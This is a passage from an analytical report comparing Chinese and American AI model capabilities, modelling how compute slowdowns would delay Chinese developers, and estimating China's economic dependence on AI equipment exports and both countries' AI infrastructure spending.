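| AISI | GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5, long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
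| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI found it nearly as good at mathematics as GPT-5.5, the newest American model, with 97 per cent against 100 on one test. But it scored 46 per cent against 79 on a set of non-public reasoning puzzles, and 44 against 78 on a private programming test. A developer can choose which results to publish, while CAISI committed to a list of tests before it saw the scores.

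CAISI's scale also shows roughly what eight months means in practice. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point difference multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 per cent chance.

Another reason is that there are several ways to turn scores into months, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in June, and American models scored 148 in December and 153 in February. The lag is six months if we measure from the December model, four if we measure from the February one, and about five if we use a smooth line through the American scores.

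According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trail closed ones by four months, and by 8 points on its index. It also finds that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, so 8 points are worth about seven months. Both lags can be right if American models have recently jumped ahead, because an open-weight model can then match the best model of four months ago and still be a long way behind the newest one.

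The smallest reported gap is measured in test scores rather than months. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found in October 2026 that the best Chinese model scored only 3 per cent below the best American one on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks. The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year. But when both models already get most questions right, a small difference in scores can mean a large difference in ability. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

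It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro to mean that China was falling further behind. But AISI found that the lag in hacking skills, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had narrowed, although it warns that open-weight models may not match the large American advances of April 2026. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the two institutes but was still far behind the leading American models. That result is uncertain because CAISI based its estimate for Kimi K3 on only 41 tasks, all about exploiting software flaws.

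### A formula for the delay

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with less computing. If training computing triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effect is the same as nine times as much computing with the old algorithms. A slowdown reduces this growth, and the delay is the time needed to make up the shortfall once growth is back to normal:

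*delay in years* = *T* × (ln *g* − ln *h*) / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

Here *g* is the factor by which training computing normally grows each year, *h* is the same yearly factor during the slowdown, *a* is the yearly improvement in algorithms, and *T* is the length of the slowdown in years. The natural logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition.

Suppose that *g* is 3, *h* is 2, *a* is 3 and the slowdown lasts two years. Training computing adjusted for better algorithms then grows 36-fold (6 × 6), instead of the 81-fold (9 × 9) it would have grown without the slowdown, so the developer is short by a factor of 2.25. At the normal growth rate of nine times a year, it needs 4.4 months to close that gap.

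These numbers are only illustrative. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 37. They also cite an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models worldwide grew four- to fivefold a year. The figure is probably lower for Chinese developers, who have trouble getting chips. China's total computing capacity grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026 by official count, and the calculations below use this as a stand-in for *g*.

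A cut in spending on chips reduces a developer's total computing by a smaller percentage than the cut itself, because the developer keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a developer has 100 chips and planned to buy 150 more, which would give it 2.5 times as many as it has now. If it buys a quarter fewer new chips than planned, it ends up with 212.5, or about 2.1 times as many.

### What if algorithms need computing too?

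The formula assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when computing is scarce. Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments and that computing is what limits them. In their model, the improvement in algorithms per year is proportional to

*A*¹⁻ᵝ × *E*ᵠ

where *A* is how good algorithms already are and *E* is the computing used for experiments. (The paper writes λ for the exponent φ.) A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. If *E* keeps growing at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at φ/β times that rate. So if the growth rate of computing halves, progress in algorithms halves too, and so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

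In this version, the delay is *T* × (ln *g* − ln *h*) / ln *g*. In the example above, it doubles from 4.4 to 8.9 months.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which progress depends on researchers' work as well as experiments. If computing grows half as fast but the number of researchers keeps rising, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study that introduced the time horizon, also predicts that limits on computing would slow progress, but that developers would partly make up for this by working harder on algorithms.

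Chinese developers probably fall between the two assumptions. They can read other laboratories' research and copy ideas that others have paid to test, so their algorithms would keep improving for a while even if the developers ran fewer experiments. Copying works less well for the most advanced American techniques, which companies often keep secret, and for problems specific to Chinese chips.

The table applies both assumptions to three of the cases. The cuts are guesses based on how the payers would probably behave. In a long stagnation, technology companies keep building but buy slightly less than they otherwise would. In a recession, they buy a third fewer chips and the state replaces a quarter of the loss. In a financial crisis, nearly all new orders stop, but the companies still receive some equipment they have already paid for.

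| Case | Cut in purchases | Length | Delay if algorithms are unaffected | Delay if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stagnation | 10% | 5 years | 1.7 months | 4.1 months |
| Recession with state support | 25% | 2 years | 1.8 months | 4.3 months |
| Financial crisis | 75% | 1 year | 3.3 months | 7.8 months |

The delay depends a lot on how fast algorithms improve. For a financial crisis, it rises from 3.3 months to 4.5 if algorithms improve only twofold a year, and falls to 1.6 if they improve 37-fold. The normal growth of computing matters much less. If computing normally grew 4.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the two delays for a financial crisis would be 3.8 and 7 months.

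The table probably overstates the delay for companies that are limited more by the supply of chips than by money, because they may still be able to buy every chip they can find with a smaller budget. The delay could also shrink if companies bought the missing chips once the economy recovered. But the table leaves out damage to Chinese chipmaking, which could slow the growth of computing long after a stagnation ended.

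A permanent slowdown is much worse than one that lasts a few years, because the delay keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which its computing grows more slowly from about 2028. In their forecast, this causes a four-year delay, from 2029 to 2033, in when AI reaches a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person a month. The delay for an 80 per cent success rate is seven years. The forecast assumes that AI systems do not take over AI research and rapidly improve algorithms without more computing. If they did, a shortage of chips might matter less than either column suggests.

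### A real cut in computing

The US rule of November 2026 on data centres abroad offers a rough check, because it reduces some laboratories' computing regardless of their finances. Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who says the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing abroad. Its next model, Kimi K4, could then arrive about six months late, around the middle of 2027.

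By the formula, one bad year would delay Moonshot by six months only if its training computing shrank by about 15 per cent instead of growing 2.5-fold, assuming its algorithms kept improving. Such a fall is plausible for a company that rents most of its chips abroad. An ordinary recession would have a much milder effect, since Moonshot would keep its existing computing as long as it could pay the rent.

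However, a late release is an imperfect measure of lost capability. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new rule could delay it until 2027. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is built on an older model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times that size. If this is even partly true, the delay overstates how much capability Zhipu has lost.

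Both laboratories' delays come partly from tighter American safeguards against copying, as well as from limited computing. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that these safeguards hurt updates to existing models first, while the loss of computing mainly affects the large runs needed for new ones. A recession would also hurt new models most, because it would reduce the computing available for those runs.

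### What could make up for the lost computing?

Chinese developers are good at getting more out of limited computing. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* describes DeepSeek research from January 2026 on a design for training larger models with fewer chips. But the formula already includes normal progress in algorithms, so only extra progress would shorten the delay. To cancel out the delay from the recession in the table, algorithms would have to improve 4.1-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, which seems possible. To cancel out the delay from the financial crisis, they would have to improve 6.4-fold in one year, with less computing for experiments. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and American laboratories can use them, so such gains don't necessarily reduce China's lag.

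Distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one, costs little compared with a large training run. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 400 billion tokens, equal to 2 per cent of the training data for a model trained on 20 trillion. But a small amount of very good data can be valuable late in training, when a model learns to do specific tasks.

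American companies might stop distillation, though a recession would not. DeepSeek has estimated internally that it is now three to six months behind the best American models and would be nine months behind if American companies blocked distillation completely, according to a source cited by The Information and relayed by South Korea's SBS. Blocking it would therefore add three to six months, which is longer than the delay the table gives for most recessions. American models now reportedly give shallower answers when they detect suspicious questions, or pass them to a weaker model. Chinese developers keep looking for ways around this, and Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta. A recession would hurt more if distillation no longer worked, because Chinese developers would have to replace it with their own data and experiments.

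Companies could also move chips from serving customers to training. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who was leading the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources", while American companies put a massive amount of computing into next-generation research. Suppose that a company uses 60 per cent of its chips for customers and 40 per cent for research. Moving a quarter of the customers' chips to research would give research 37.5 per cent more, almost exactly offsetting two years of the recession in the table. Customers would then get only a little over half of the computing planned for them. A company short of cash is more likely to cut research to keep its paying customers.

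The customers' chips may also be unsuitable for training, since they are often Chinese. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Huawei has been working with DeepSeek and Zhipu to improve training on its chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be critical in deciding whether systems built on Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

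China could concentrate its computing in fewer laboratories. It has more than 1,100 large language models, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry needs a shakeout to become profitable. A laboratory that took over an equally large rival's computing would have twice as much for training, which by the formula would put it almost four months ahead of its earlier path. That could cancel out the delay from a recession for the laboratories that survived. The gain would be smaller if the two companies' chips were of different types or in different places. Most of the 1,100 models also use very little computing, so closing down their makers would free few chips. China would also try fewer new ideas if it had fewer laboratories.

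### What researchers say, and whether they would leave

Leading Chinese researchers mostly say their main problem is chips rather than money. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Tang later sounded more confident. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap* reports that when Elon Musk predicted in June that China would not match Anthropic's best model until early 2027, Tang replied, "Won't take that long."

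The new American restrictions have since damaged morale. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information in November, "We are finished," and said that many colleagues wanted to leave AI training for other work. A recession could have a similar effect if companies cut experiments, because researchers who cannot test their ideas have less reason to stay.

Losing some researchers would not necessarily cause a long delay. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers' work, permanently losing a tenth of them would eventually leave algorithms about 6.5 per cent less efficient than they would have been, a delay of less than two weeks. But the model treats all researchers as equally good, and losing the few people who know how to keep a very large training run going could delay a laboratory by months.

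It is unclear how many researchers would emigrate. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more and more of them stay there to work. Chinese laboratories have also attracted people who trained in the United States. A recession in China alone would make American salaries more tempting, and each researcher who moved would help a rival as well as weaken a Chinese laboratory. If AI companies in both countries were cutting jobs, researchers would have fewer places to go.

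Researchers who lose their jobs but stay in China would take their knowledge to other laboratories. Many of the leading researchers know each other from Tsinghua University, where Tang taught Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. They also publish much of their work. A bankruptcy would therefore destroy less knowledge than it would in a more secretive industry. A laboratory that lost researchers could hire engineers from other technology companies, who would need time to learn to train frontier models.

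## How much does China's economy now depend on AI, and what if the global AI boom ends?

Chinese factories make many of the servers, circuit boards and other parts used in data centres around the world. Sales of this equipment supported China's economy during the 2026 slowdown. If the world spent less on AI, China's growth would slow and its AI developers' finances would weaken.

### How much growth comes from AI?

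The research firm Capital Economics estimates that electronics and information technology contributed 1.4 percentage points, or about a third, of China's 4.3 per cent year-on-year GDP growth in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Investor.bg. The two industries accounted for more than half of growth from the previous quarter. In the same report, the investment bank China International Capital Corporation (CICC) estimated that AI-related exports contributed 1.1 percentage points to growth from January to April, almost three times as much as in 2025.

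Trivium China compared the output of computers, AI and electronics with that of all other manufacturing in October. The lowest estimate is by the economist Lu Zhe (2026), in *AI如何拉动中国经济？与美国有何差异？*

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics | April–June 2026 | Electronics and information technology | 1.4 of 4.3 points of growth |
| CICC | January–April 2026 | AI-related exports, in current prices | 1.1 points of growth |
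| Trivium China | October 2026 | Output of computers, AI and electronics | Almost +20%, against about +3% for other manufacturing |
| Lu Zhe | 2025–2026 | AI industries, their suppliers and customers, and exports | 0.3 to 0.5 points of growth |

An industry's contribution to GDP is its value added, meaning its sales minus what it pays other firms for parts and services. Capital Economics' figure therefore correctly excludes imported components. But it includes phones, televisions and ordinary software, which people would buy even without an AI boom, so it probably overstates AI's contribution.

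CICC measured growth in current prices, so higher memory chip prices raise its figure even if factories ship no more chips. The official growth rate removes price changes, so subtracting the 1.1 points from it would not give China's growth without AI.

Trivium's figures are growth rates, so their importance depends on the size of the sector. Total industrial output grew 4.8 per cent in October. For growth rates of 20 and 3 per cent to average 4.8, computers and electronics must make up about a tenth of output and have supplied about 2 of the 4.8 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the total also includes mining and utilities. Still, the rest of industry seems to have supplied more than half of the growth, so Trivium goes too far in writing that nearly all of the economy's momentum comes from this sector. The claim fits investment better, since Trivium estimates that investment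 in computers and electronics rose about 13 per cent in October, while manufacturing investment outside the sector fell 12 per cent.

CICC's figures imply that AI exports added a little under 0.4 points in 2025, which is within Lu Zhe's range, so Lu's estimate is less of an outlier than it looks. The two differ mostly on 2026, and Lu published in early June, before much of the export surge.

Some estimates are much larger. Liu Qiao, a finance professor at Peking University who advises the government, says that AI-related industries make up about 17 per cent of GDP. That share must include many firms that only supply AI companies or use their products. Goldman Sachs, for example, counts more than 3,000 Chinese companies in the AI supply chain, including some that generate electricity.

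### Why exports overstate the effect

If a Chinese factory exports a server for US$100,000 after paying US$70,000 for imported memory and processors, exports rise by US$100,000 but GDP rises by only US$30,000. If the imported parts then cost US$20,000 more and the factory raises its price to US$120,000, the value of the export rises by a fifth, but China still earns US$30,000.

Chinese electronics exports contain a lot of foreign chips. South Korea sold China US$105.4 billion of semiconductors in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Why China's trade surplus turns out to benefit the world?* (2026). Some of these chips stayed in China, in phones and data centres, and much of the increase came from higher prices. In October, China's total imports grew 41.6 per cent, faster than its exports.

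Imports are also a poor measure of foreign components because they include gold. China imported US$209.2 billion of gold in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to etnet's *中國前10個月黃金進口額創新高，超萬億美元貿易順差規模仍被低估* (2026). Gold accounts for at least a sixth of the rise in imports.

If imported parts made up half the value of AI-related exports, CICC's figure of 1.1 points would fall to about 0.55, unless CICC had already subtracted those parts. For the same reason, a bust would directly reduce GDP by less than the value of the lost exports. If exports of the server in the example fell by US$10 billion, imports would fall by US$7 billion and GDP by US$3 billion, before counting the lost spending of workers and suppliers.

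### Factories in China, data centres in America

AI raises American growth mainly through domestic spending on construction and equipment. Data-centre spending accounted for more than a quarter of American growth in 2025, according to the Bloomberg report. About a quarter of American AI spending goes abroad, much of it to Asia, and China gains mostly as a manufacturer.

China also builds data centres, but on a smaller scale. Ji reports in *As China’s economy lumbers amid property crisis, why hasn’t AI helped* that Lu Ting, chief China economist at the Japanese bank Nomura, puts the country's AI investment at a little over 1 trillion yuan a year. That is about 0.7 per cent of GDP. Lu says AI investment's share of the economy in China is only a third of its share in the United States.

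China depends on American data centres more than its direct trade with the United States suggests. About 10 per cent of Chinese exports went directly to the United States in October, while a group of Asia-Pacific economies took 18.6 per cent, according to Newmoney's *Παγκόσμιο εμπόριο* (2026). Capital Economics finds that these economies increasingly use Chinese goods to make products for the American market.

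Trivium's Joe Peissel points out that AI also looks so important in China because other industries are doing badly. A contribution of 1.4 percentage points is a third of growth when the economy grows 4.3 per cent, but it would be less than a fifth if it grew 8 per cent.

### If the world bought less AI equipment

Banks mostly expect the boom to continue through 2027 at a slower pace. DBS forecasts that Chinese exports will grow 10 per cent that year and GDP 4.3 per cent, while Goldman Sachs expects GDP growth of 4.5 per cent, according to Global Times' *Foreign financial institutions bullish on China’s 2027 growth* (2026). Macquarie expects export growth to start slowing in the first quarter, The Straits Times reports. But Capital Economics forecasts that AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow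 U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

American politics could make the fall come sooner. In the November 2026 elections, voters decided on 40 local measures to restrict data centres, and in 30 of them more than 70 per cent voted for limits, according to *The China Shock in the AI Era* (Huang, 2026). *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Economics thinks a slower American build-out could hurt China economically more than it helps China strategically.

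China's growth would fall even if exports of AI equipment only stopped rising. If electronics and information technology levelled off, growth would lose the 1.4 percentage points that Capital Economics attributes to them, dropping from 4.3 per cent to 2.9 per cent. Electronics output grew 15 per cent in the first half of 2026. If both industries grew at roughly that rate, they make up about 9 per cent of GDP, and a 10 per cent fall in their output would subtract another 0.9 points, leaving growth at 2 per cent.

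This is a severe case, since much of these industries' output has nothing to do with AI. But it leaves out the knock-on effects on other firms, and it starts from the official growth rate. If true growth is 1 to 2.5 points lower, the economy in this case would grow by 1 per cent at best and might shrink.

Orders for parts could also fall much faster than spending on data centres. In a shortage, a buyer that needs 100 memory chips a month may order 120 to build up a stock. If its needs then fall by 10 per cent, to 90, it may take 20 from that stock and order only 70, a cut of more than 40 per cent.

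On the other hand, data centres take years to build, and Stephen Brown of Capital Economics expects owners to finish many of those they have started. His colleague Neil Shearing estimates that a retreat from AI would cut American growth by only about 0.3 percentage points and hurt equipment suppliers more, above all Taiwan and South Korea. China sells a much wider range of goods than either, but while its households are cautious, it has little besides exports to support growth. Dave Chia of Moody's Analytics calls exports China's "single external engine" in KBC's *China’s growth accelerates as AI export boom outweighs domestic weakness*.

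### Less money for Chinese AI, but cheaper equipment

Investors value AI companies partly by comparing them with similar ones in other countries. If American AI shares collapsed, DeepSeek and Moonshot would probably have to list at lower prices or wait, and Alibaba would raise less from the planned listing of its chip business. Venture funding would also shrink, because much of it comes from ordinary companies, including some that profit from the boom.

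The technology giants would find it harder to borrow after a global bust. Chinese banks are keen to lend to them now, but lenders would then see AI data centres as the risky part of the economy. The giants' cloud businesses would also lose revenue if start-ups rented less computing.

Local governments would lose some tax revenue, though much less than they have lost from falling land sales. China refunds most value-added tax on exports, so the loss would come mainly from taxes on profits and wages. If manufacturers' profits fell by 100 billion yuan and were taxed at the 15 per cent rate for high-tech companies, China would collect 15 billion yuan less. Local governments get 40 per cent of this tax, so they would lose 6 billion yuan, compared with a fall of about 620 billion yuan in their income from land sales in nine months. The loss would be serious only for cities that depend on electronics.

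Chinese developers would gain from cheaper equipment. Suppose that memory makes up 30 per cent of a server's cost, processors 50 per cent and everything else 20 per cent. If the price of memory halves, the server costs 15 per cent less. A company whose budget has fallen by 30 per cent would then buy 18 per cent fewer servers instead of 30 per cent fewer. If processors also became 20 per cent cheaper, it would buy only 7 per cent fewer.

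Cheaper memory would hurt Chinese chipmaking because CXMT would lose the profits that could pay for new HBM production. It would then need more help from the state or shareholders.

A bust would also leave Nvidia and the owners of data centres abroad looking for customers. Chinese companies could legally use the spare chips only if the American government allowed it. American officials might grant more licences to help struggling suppliers, but this is conjecture, and they might equally see a chance to extend America's lead. Ordinary memory and the chips China can already buy would most likely become cheaper, while the best chips would stay hard to get.

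### Why a property slump is different

China's property slump has hurt households, builders and local governments, but it has left export orders and demand for AI shares largely intact. It also encouraged some cities to build AI data centres, and technology companies were able to raise their spending while the rest of the economy weakened.

A global AI bust would remove this protection, since exports, share prices and willingness to lend would all fall for the same reason. A company could not make up for lower cloud revenue by selling shares, because its share price would have fallen too. Nor could it count on support from a rich local government or other technology firms. A recession that starts with AI would therefore do the most harm to Chinese AI, even if GDP fell no further than in another housing crash.

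American companies would also cut back, so Chinese models would not necessarily fall further behind. But they would improve more slowly than they otherwise would have, unless cheaper equipment made up for the smaller budgets.

### Can AI end the slowdown?

So far, AI has helped China's economy mainly by creating demand for goods its factories make. Using AI within China could help for longer by raising output per worker. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) connects the government's AI plans with its efforts to manage the structural slowdown. Official guidelines call for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These are targets for use, and a company can use AI widely without producing much more.

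In early 2025, after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Goldman Sachs estimated that productivity gains from generative AI would be adding 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year to China's growth by 2030, up from its earlier estimate of 0.1. It expected more than 30 per cent of adoption to have taken place by then. The eventual gain would be smaller than in the United States, at about 8 per cent of GDP compared with 15 per cent, because more Chinese people do physical work. Finance, professional services and similar fields, where AI can take over many tasks, make up less than 3 per cent of Chinese jobs and 14 per cent of American ones.

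Goldman describes the 8 per cent both as a gain over ten years and as the total effect after full adoption, which it expects within 15 years. The second description fits better with such a small effect by 2030.

An extra 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points of growth would help but could not end the slowdown. China's growth fell by 0.7 points between the first and second quarters of 2026. Goldman notes that the working-age population may shrink by a quarter over 25 years, or more than 1 per cent a year. If labour accounts for about half of output, that decline would take nearly 0.6 points off growth each year, and AI would offset roughly a third to a half of that by 2030. The gain could be larger because models have improved greatly since Goldman published its estimate, though companies usually take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

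The direct boost from making AI equipment will probably fade too. Goldman's chief China economist, Hui Shan, said in July 2026 that AI may follow other high-tech industries, which add a lot to growth while small and fast-growing but less once they mature (udn, *高盛：陸投資占GDP比重未來恐跌破30%、AI產業難支撐經濟增速*, 2026).

### A wider divide inside China

Lu Ting of Nomura doubts that AI can do for China what it has done for the United States, and argues that AI may widen the gap between the strong and weak parts of China's economy. He says that China's AI investment is far smaller than its property investment was in the 2010s, that American companies can raise money more easily than Chinese ones, and that China could not buy enough chips even if it wanted to invest more.

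The figures support his point about size. Property investment was a little over 8 trillion yuan in 2025. It fell 21.6 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, and a decline at that rate over the full year would remove about 1.7 trillion yuan, more than China's annual investment in AI. Building flats also employed millions of people without much education, who cannot easily move to jobs in chip factories.

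One reply is that China benefits from AI through exports, which investment figures don't capture. Julian Evans-Pritchard of Capital Economics thinks AI could be a key source of resilience through 2027, but says it won't solve China's wider problems. Another reply is that a growing gap between electronics and the rest of the economy does no harm by itself. If electronics grows 20 per cent and everything else 3 per cent, the economy is better off than if everything grew 3 per cent.

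That is true as long as the boom does not make the weak industries weaker, but it may. Large export earnings push up the yuan, which makes Chinese furniture and clothing more expensive abroad. More expensive memory chips raise costs for phone and car makers. Strong headline growth also gives Beijing less reason to help households. Lu is probably right that AI widens the divide, but these effects look small compared with the damage from the property slump.

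### Weak demand and cheap services

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue more broadly that an industrial revolution needs sustained demand as well as inventions, and that China is trapped in a cycle of weak demand, overcapacity, high unemployment and falling prices. In their view, automation cannot solve a shortage of buyers because it adds to what the economy can produce. They trace the problem to one-party rule, under which the state controls resources that would otherwise raise household incomes.

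Guo and Xu's strongest point is that lower wages make fewer uses of AI profitable in China than in the United States. A program that saves an office worker ten hours a month is worth 400 yuan to an employer who pays 40 yuan an hour, and 2,000 yuan to one who pays 200, but the computing costs at least as much in China as in the United States. Guo and Xu add that leading Chinese models often cost users little or nothing, which leaves their makers with less money to improve them.

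Their historical claim, that no industrial revolution has emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism, is weaker. Very few people in Britain could vote when its industrial revolution began. Imperial Germany later led the world in chemicals and was a leader in electrical engineering, although its government did not answer to parliament.

Later events have also weakened parts of their case. Prices in China are rising again, though mainly because of energy and electronics, so the underlying shortage of demand remains. Chinese companies are buying much more AI, as Alibaba's 53 per cent growth in AI cloud and computing revenue shows. Foreign customers can also make up for weak demand at home, at least for equipment. But China cannot rely on exports indefinitely. European leaders want more curbs on Chinese goods, and Huang warns that Chinese exports and AI could together add far more output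 than the world's consumers can afford to buy.

Job losses could make the shortage of demand worse. For example, a firm might replace ten clerks, who each spend 70,000 yuan a year, with software that costs 300,000. Until the clerks find other work, they may spend up to 700,000 yuan less. If the owners spend 200,000 of what they save and the software company spends its 300,000 on servers and power, total spending in China still falls by up to 200,000 yuan, and by more if the servers contain imported chips. Goldman Sachs warned that job losses from AI "could exacerbate deflation, erode confidence, and further weaken the economy".

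People may also save more before they lose their jobs. Hui Shan thinks workers' fear of being replaced could already affect how much they spend, and workers with that fear are unlikely to pay for a chatbot.

In a slump, businesses may still buy AI to save on wages, but a firm whose own prices are falling will press its AI supplier for a discount. A supplier that cuts its price by 75 per cent, as DeepSeek did for one model, has to sell four times as much to earn the same revenue. AI use could therefore grow quickly while the companies that develop it earn very little.

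Loo (2024), in *중국에서 AI의 경제 효과는 생각보다 크다*, forecast that AI would raise Chinese employment by 16 per cent over two decades. Even if that is right, job losses may come first. Goldman expected the number of displaced workers to jump a few years after 2025, once AI was ready for mass use, and said that they might need several years to find work in other industries. If the jump comes around 2028, when Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall, China could lose office jobs and export orders at the same time.

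## Would a weaker economy change Beijing's aims and its competition with the United States?

American technology companies spend five to seven times as much on AI infrastructure as Chinese ones. A recession in China alone would widen that gap, but one that hit both countries might not. Beijing's response is harder to predict, because economic weakness has made some governments more cautious and others more reckless.

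### How much more America spends

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of up to US$725 billion for 2026, according to The Straits Times. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans, while Microsoft cut its own by US$5 billion because suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the total at US$720 to 740 billion at the end of October.

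Counts of Chinese spending include different companies. The table compares SemiAnalysis's count of four companies with three broader counts. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* gives the figures from Moody's, a rating agency. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* adds telecom operators, Huawei and independent data-centre owners. The highest count, by a team linked to the think tank China Finance 40 Forum, appears in The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

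| Count for 2026 | China, US$ billion | United States, US$ billion | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies in each country | about 100 | 725 | 14% |
| Moody's | about 140 | over 785 | 18% |
| Rhodium Group | 139 | about 800 | 17% |
| China Finance 40 Forum team | about 220 | 840 | 26% |

The think tank's Chinese total includes US$60 billion for training and running models. If part of that money goes to renting chips that another company bought this year, the total includes the same computing twice. Without the US$60 billion, China's share is 19 per cent, close to the Moody's and Rhodium figures.

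A dollar also buys more data-centre capacity in China, where Goldman Sachs says construction costs are much lower. The bank says Chinese capacity had reached 60 per cent of the American level by mid-2025. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count a little over 24 gigawatts in China, or 43 per cent of the 56 gigawatts they expect in the United States at the end of 2026. They add that published estimates for China differ 15-fold. Both comparisons include ordinary data centres and measure electricity supply instead of computing power.

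China can build data centers cheaply, but expensive chips can cancel out the savings. Suppose that Chinese companies spend US$140 billion, a fifth of it on buildings and the rest on chips and servers. If building costs half as much as in the United States, the US$28 billion spent on buildings buys what would cost US$56 billion there. Goldman expects Chinese chips to make up more than half of shipments in China this year, UDN reports. Suppose, then, that half of the remaining US$112 billion goes on Chinese chips, and that they cost three times as much as imports for the same computing, the middle of Goldman's range. The US$112 billion would then buy equipment worth only about US$75 billion at import prices. The total comes to about US$131 billion at American prices, slightly less than the US$140 billion spent.

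### A slump in one country or in both

By Moody's count, American companies spend 5.6 times as much as Chinese ones. If a recession cut Chinese spending by a quarter and American spending continued as planned, the ratio would rise to 7.5. If both fell by a quarter, it would stay at 5.6. If Chinese companies cut spending by 40 per cent because their profits are smaller, and American companies cut theirs by a quarter, it would be 7. The two countries' total computing would change more slowly than these ratios, since companies keep the chips they already have.

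A recession in China alone might also add two to four months to the capability lag between Chinese and American models, which is about half a year. A slump that slowed developers equally in both countries would leave the lag roughly unchanged.

Forecasts of the ratio of American to Chinese spending in 2027 differ by as much as a mild recession would change it. Moody's expects Chinese companies to spend US$165 billion and American companies nearly US$1 trillion, which would raise the ratio to about 6. Rhodium expects spending of US$193 billion in China, which would lower the ratio to about 5.

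American companies are also running short of cash. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had free cash flow of US$36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and −US$45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft's was still positive. After the results, the four companies lost almost US$900 billion of market value. Yicai reports that the rating agency S&P expects the six largest American builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

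Companies in the two countries fill this gap from different sources. Five large American companies raised a net US$163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, mainly through long-term bonds, compared with US$90 billion in all of 2025, according to Rhodium Group. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and share sales. Private investors put US$285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and US$12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026).

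A panic among bond investors would hurt American companies first. If they had to cut spending by a quarter while Chinese companies cut nothing, American spending would fall to 4.2 times Chinese spending. But China would probably not escape, because its factories supply American data centres and its AI companies need investors who watch American share prices. The STAR 50, an index of Shanghai technology shares, had already fallen 43 per cent between late July and late November.

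### Does weak growth bring lighter rules?

Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). When China's leaders think the country is behind in technology, they loosen the rules so that companies can grow. When they feel strong, they tighten control. A weak economy also encourages them to loosen the rules, because a government can tolerate harm to companies more easily in a boom.

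| Period | Economy | China's view of its own AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
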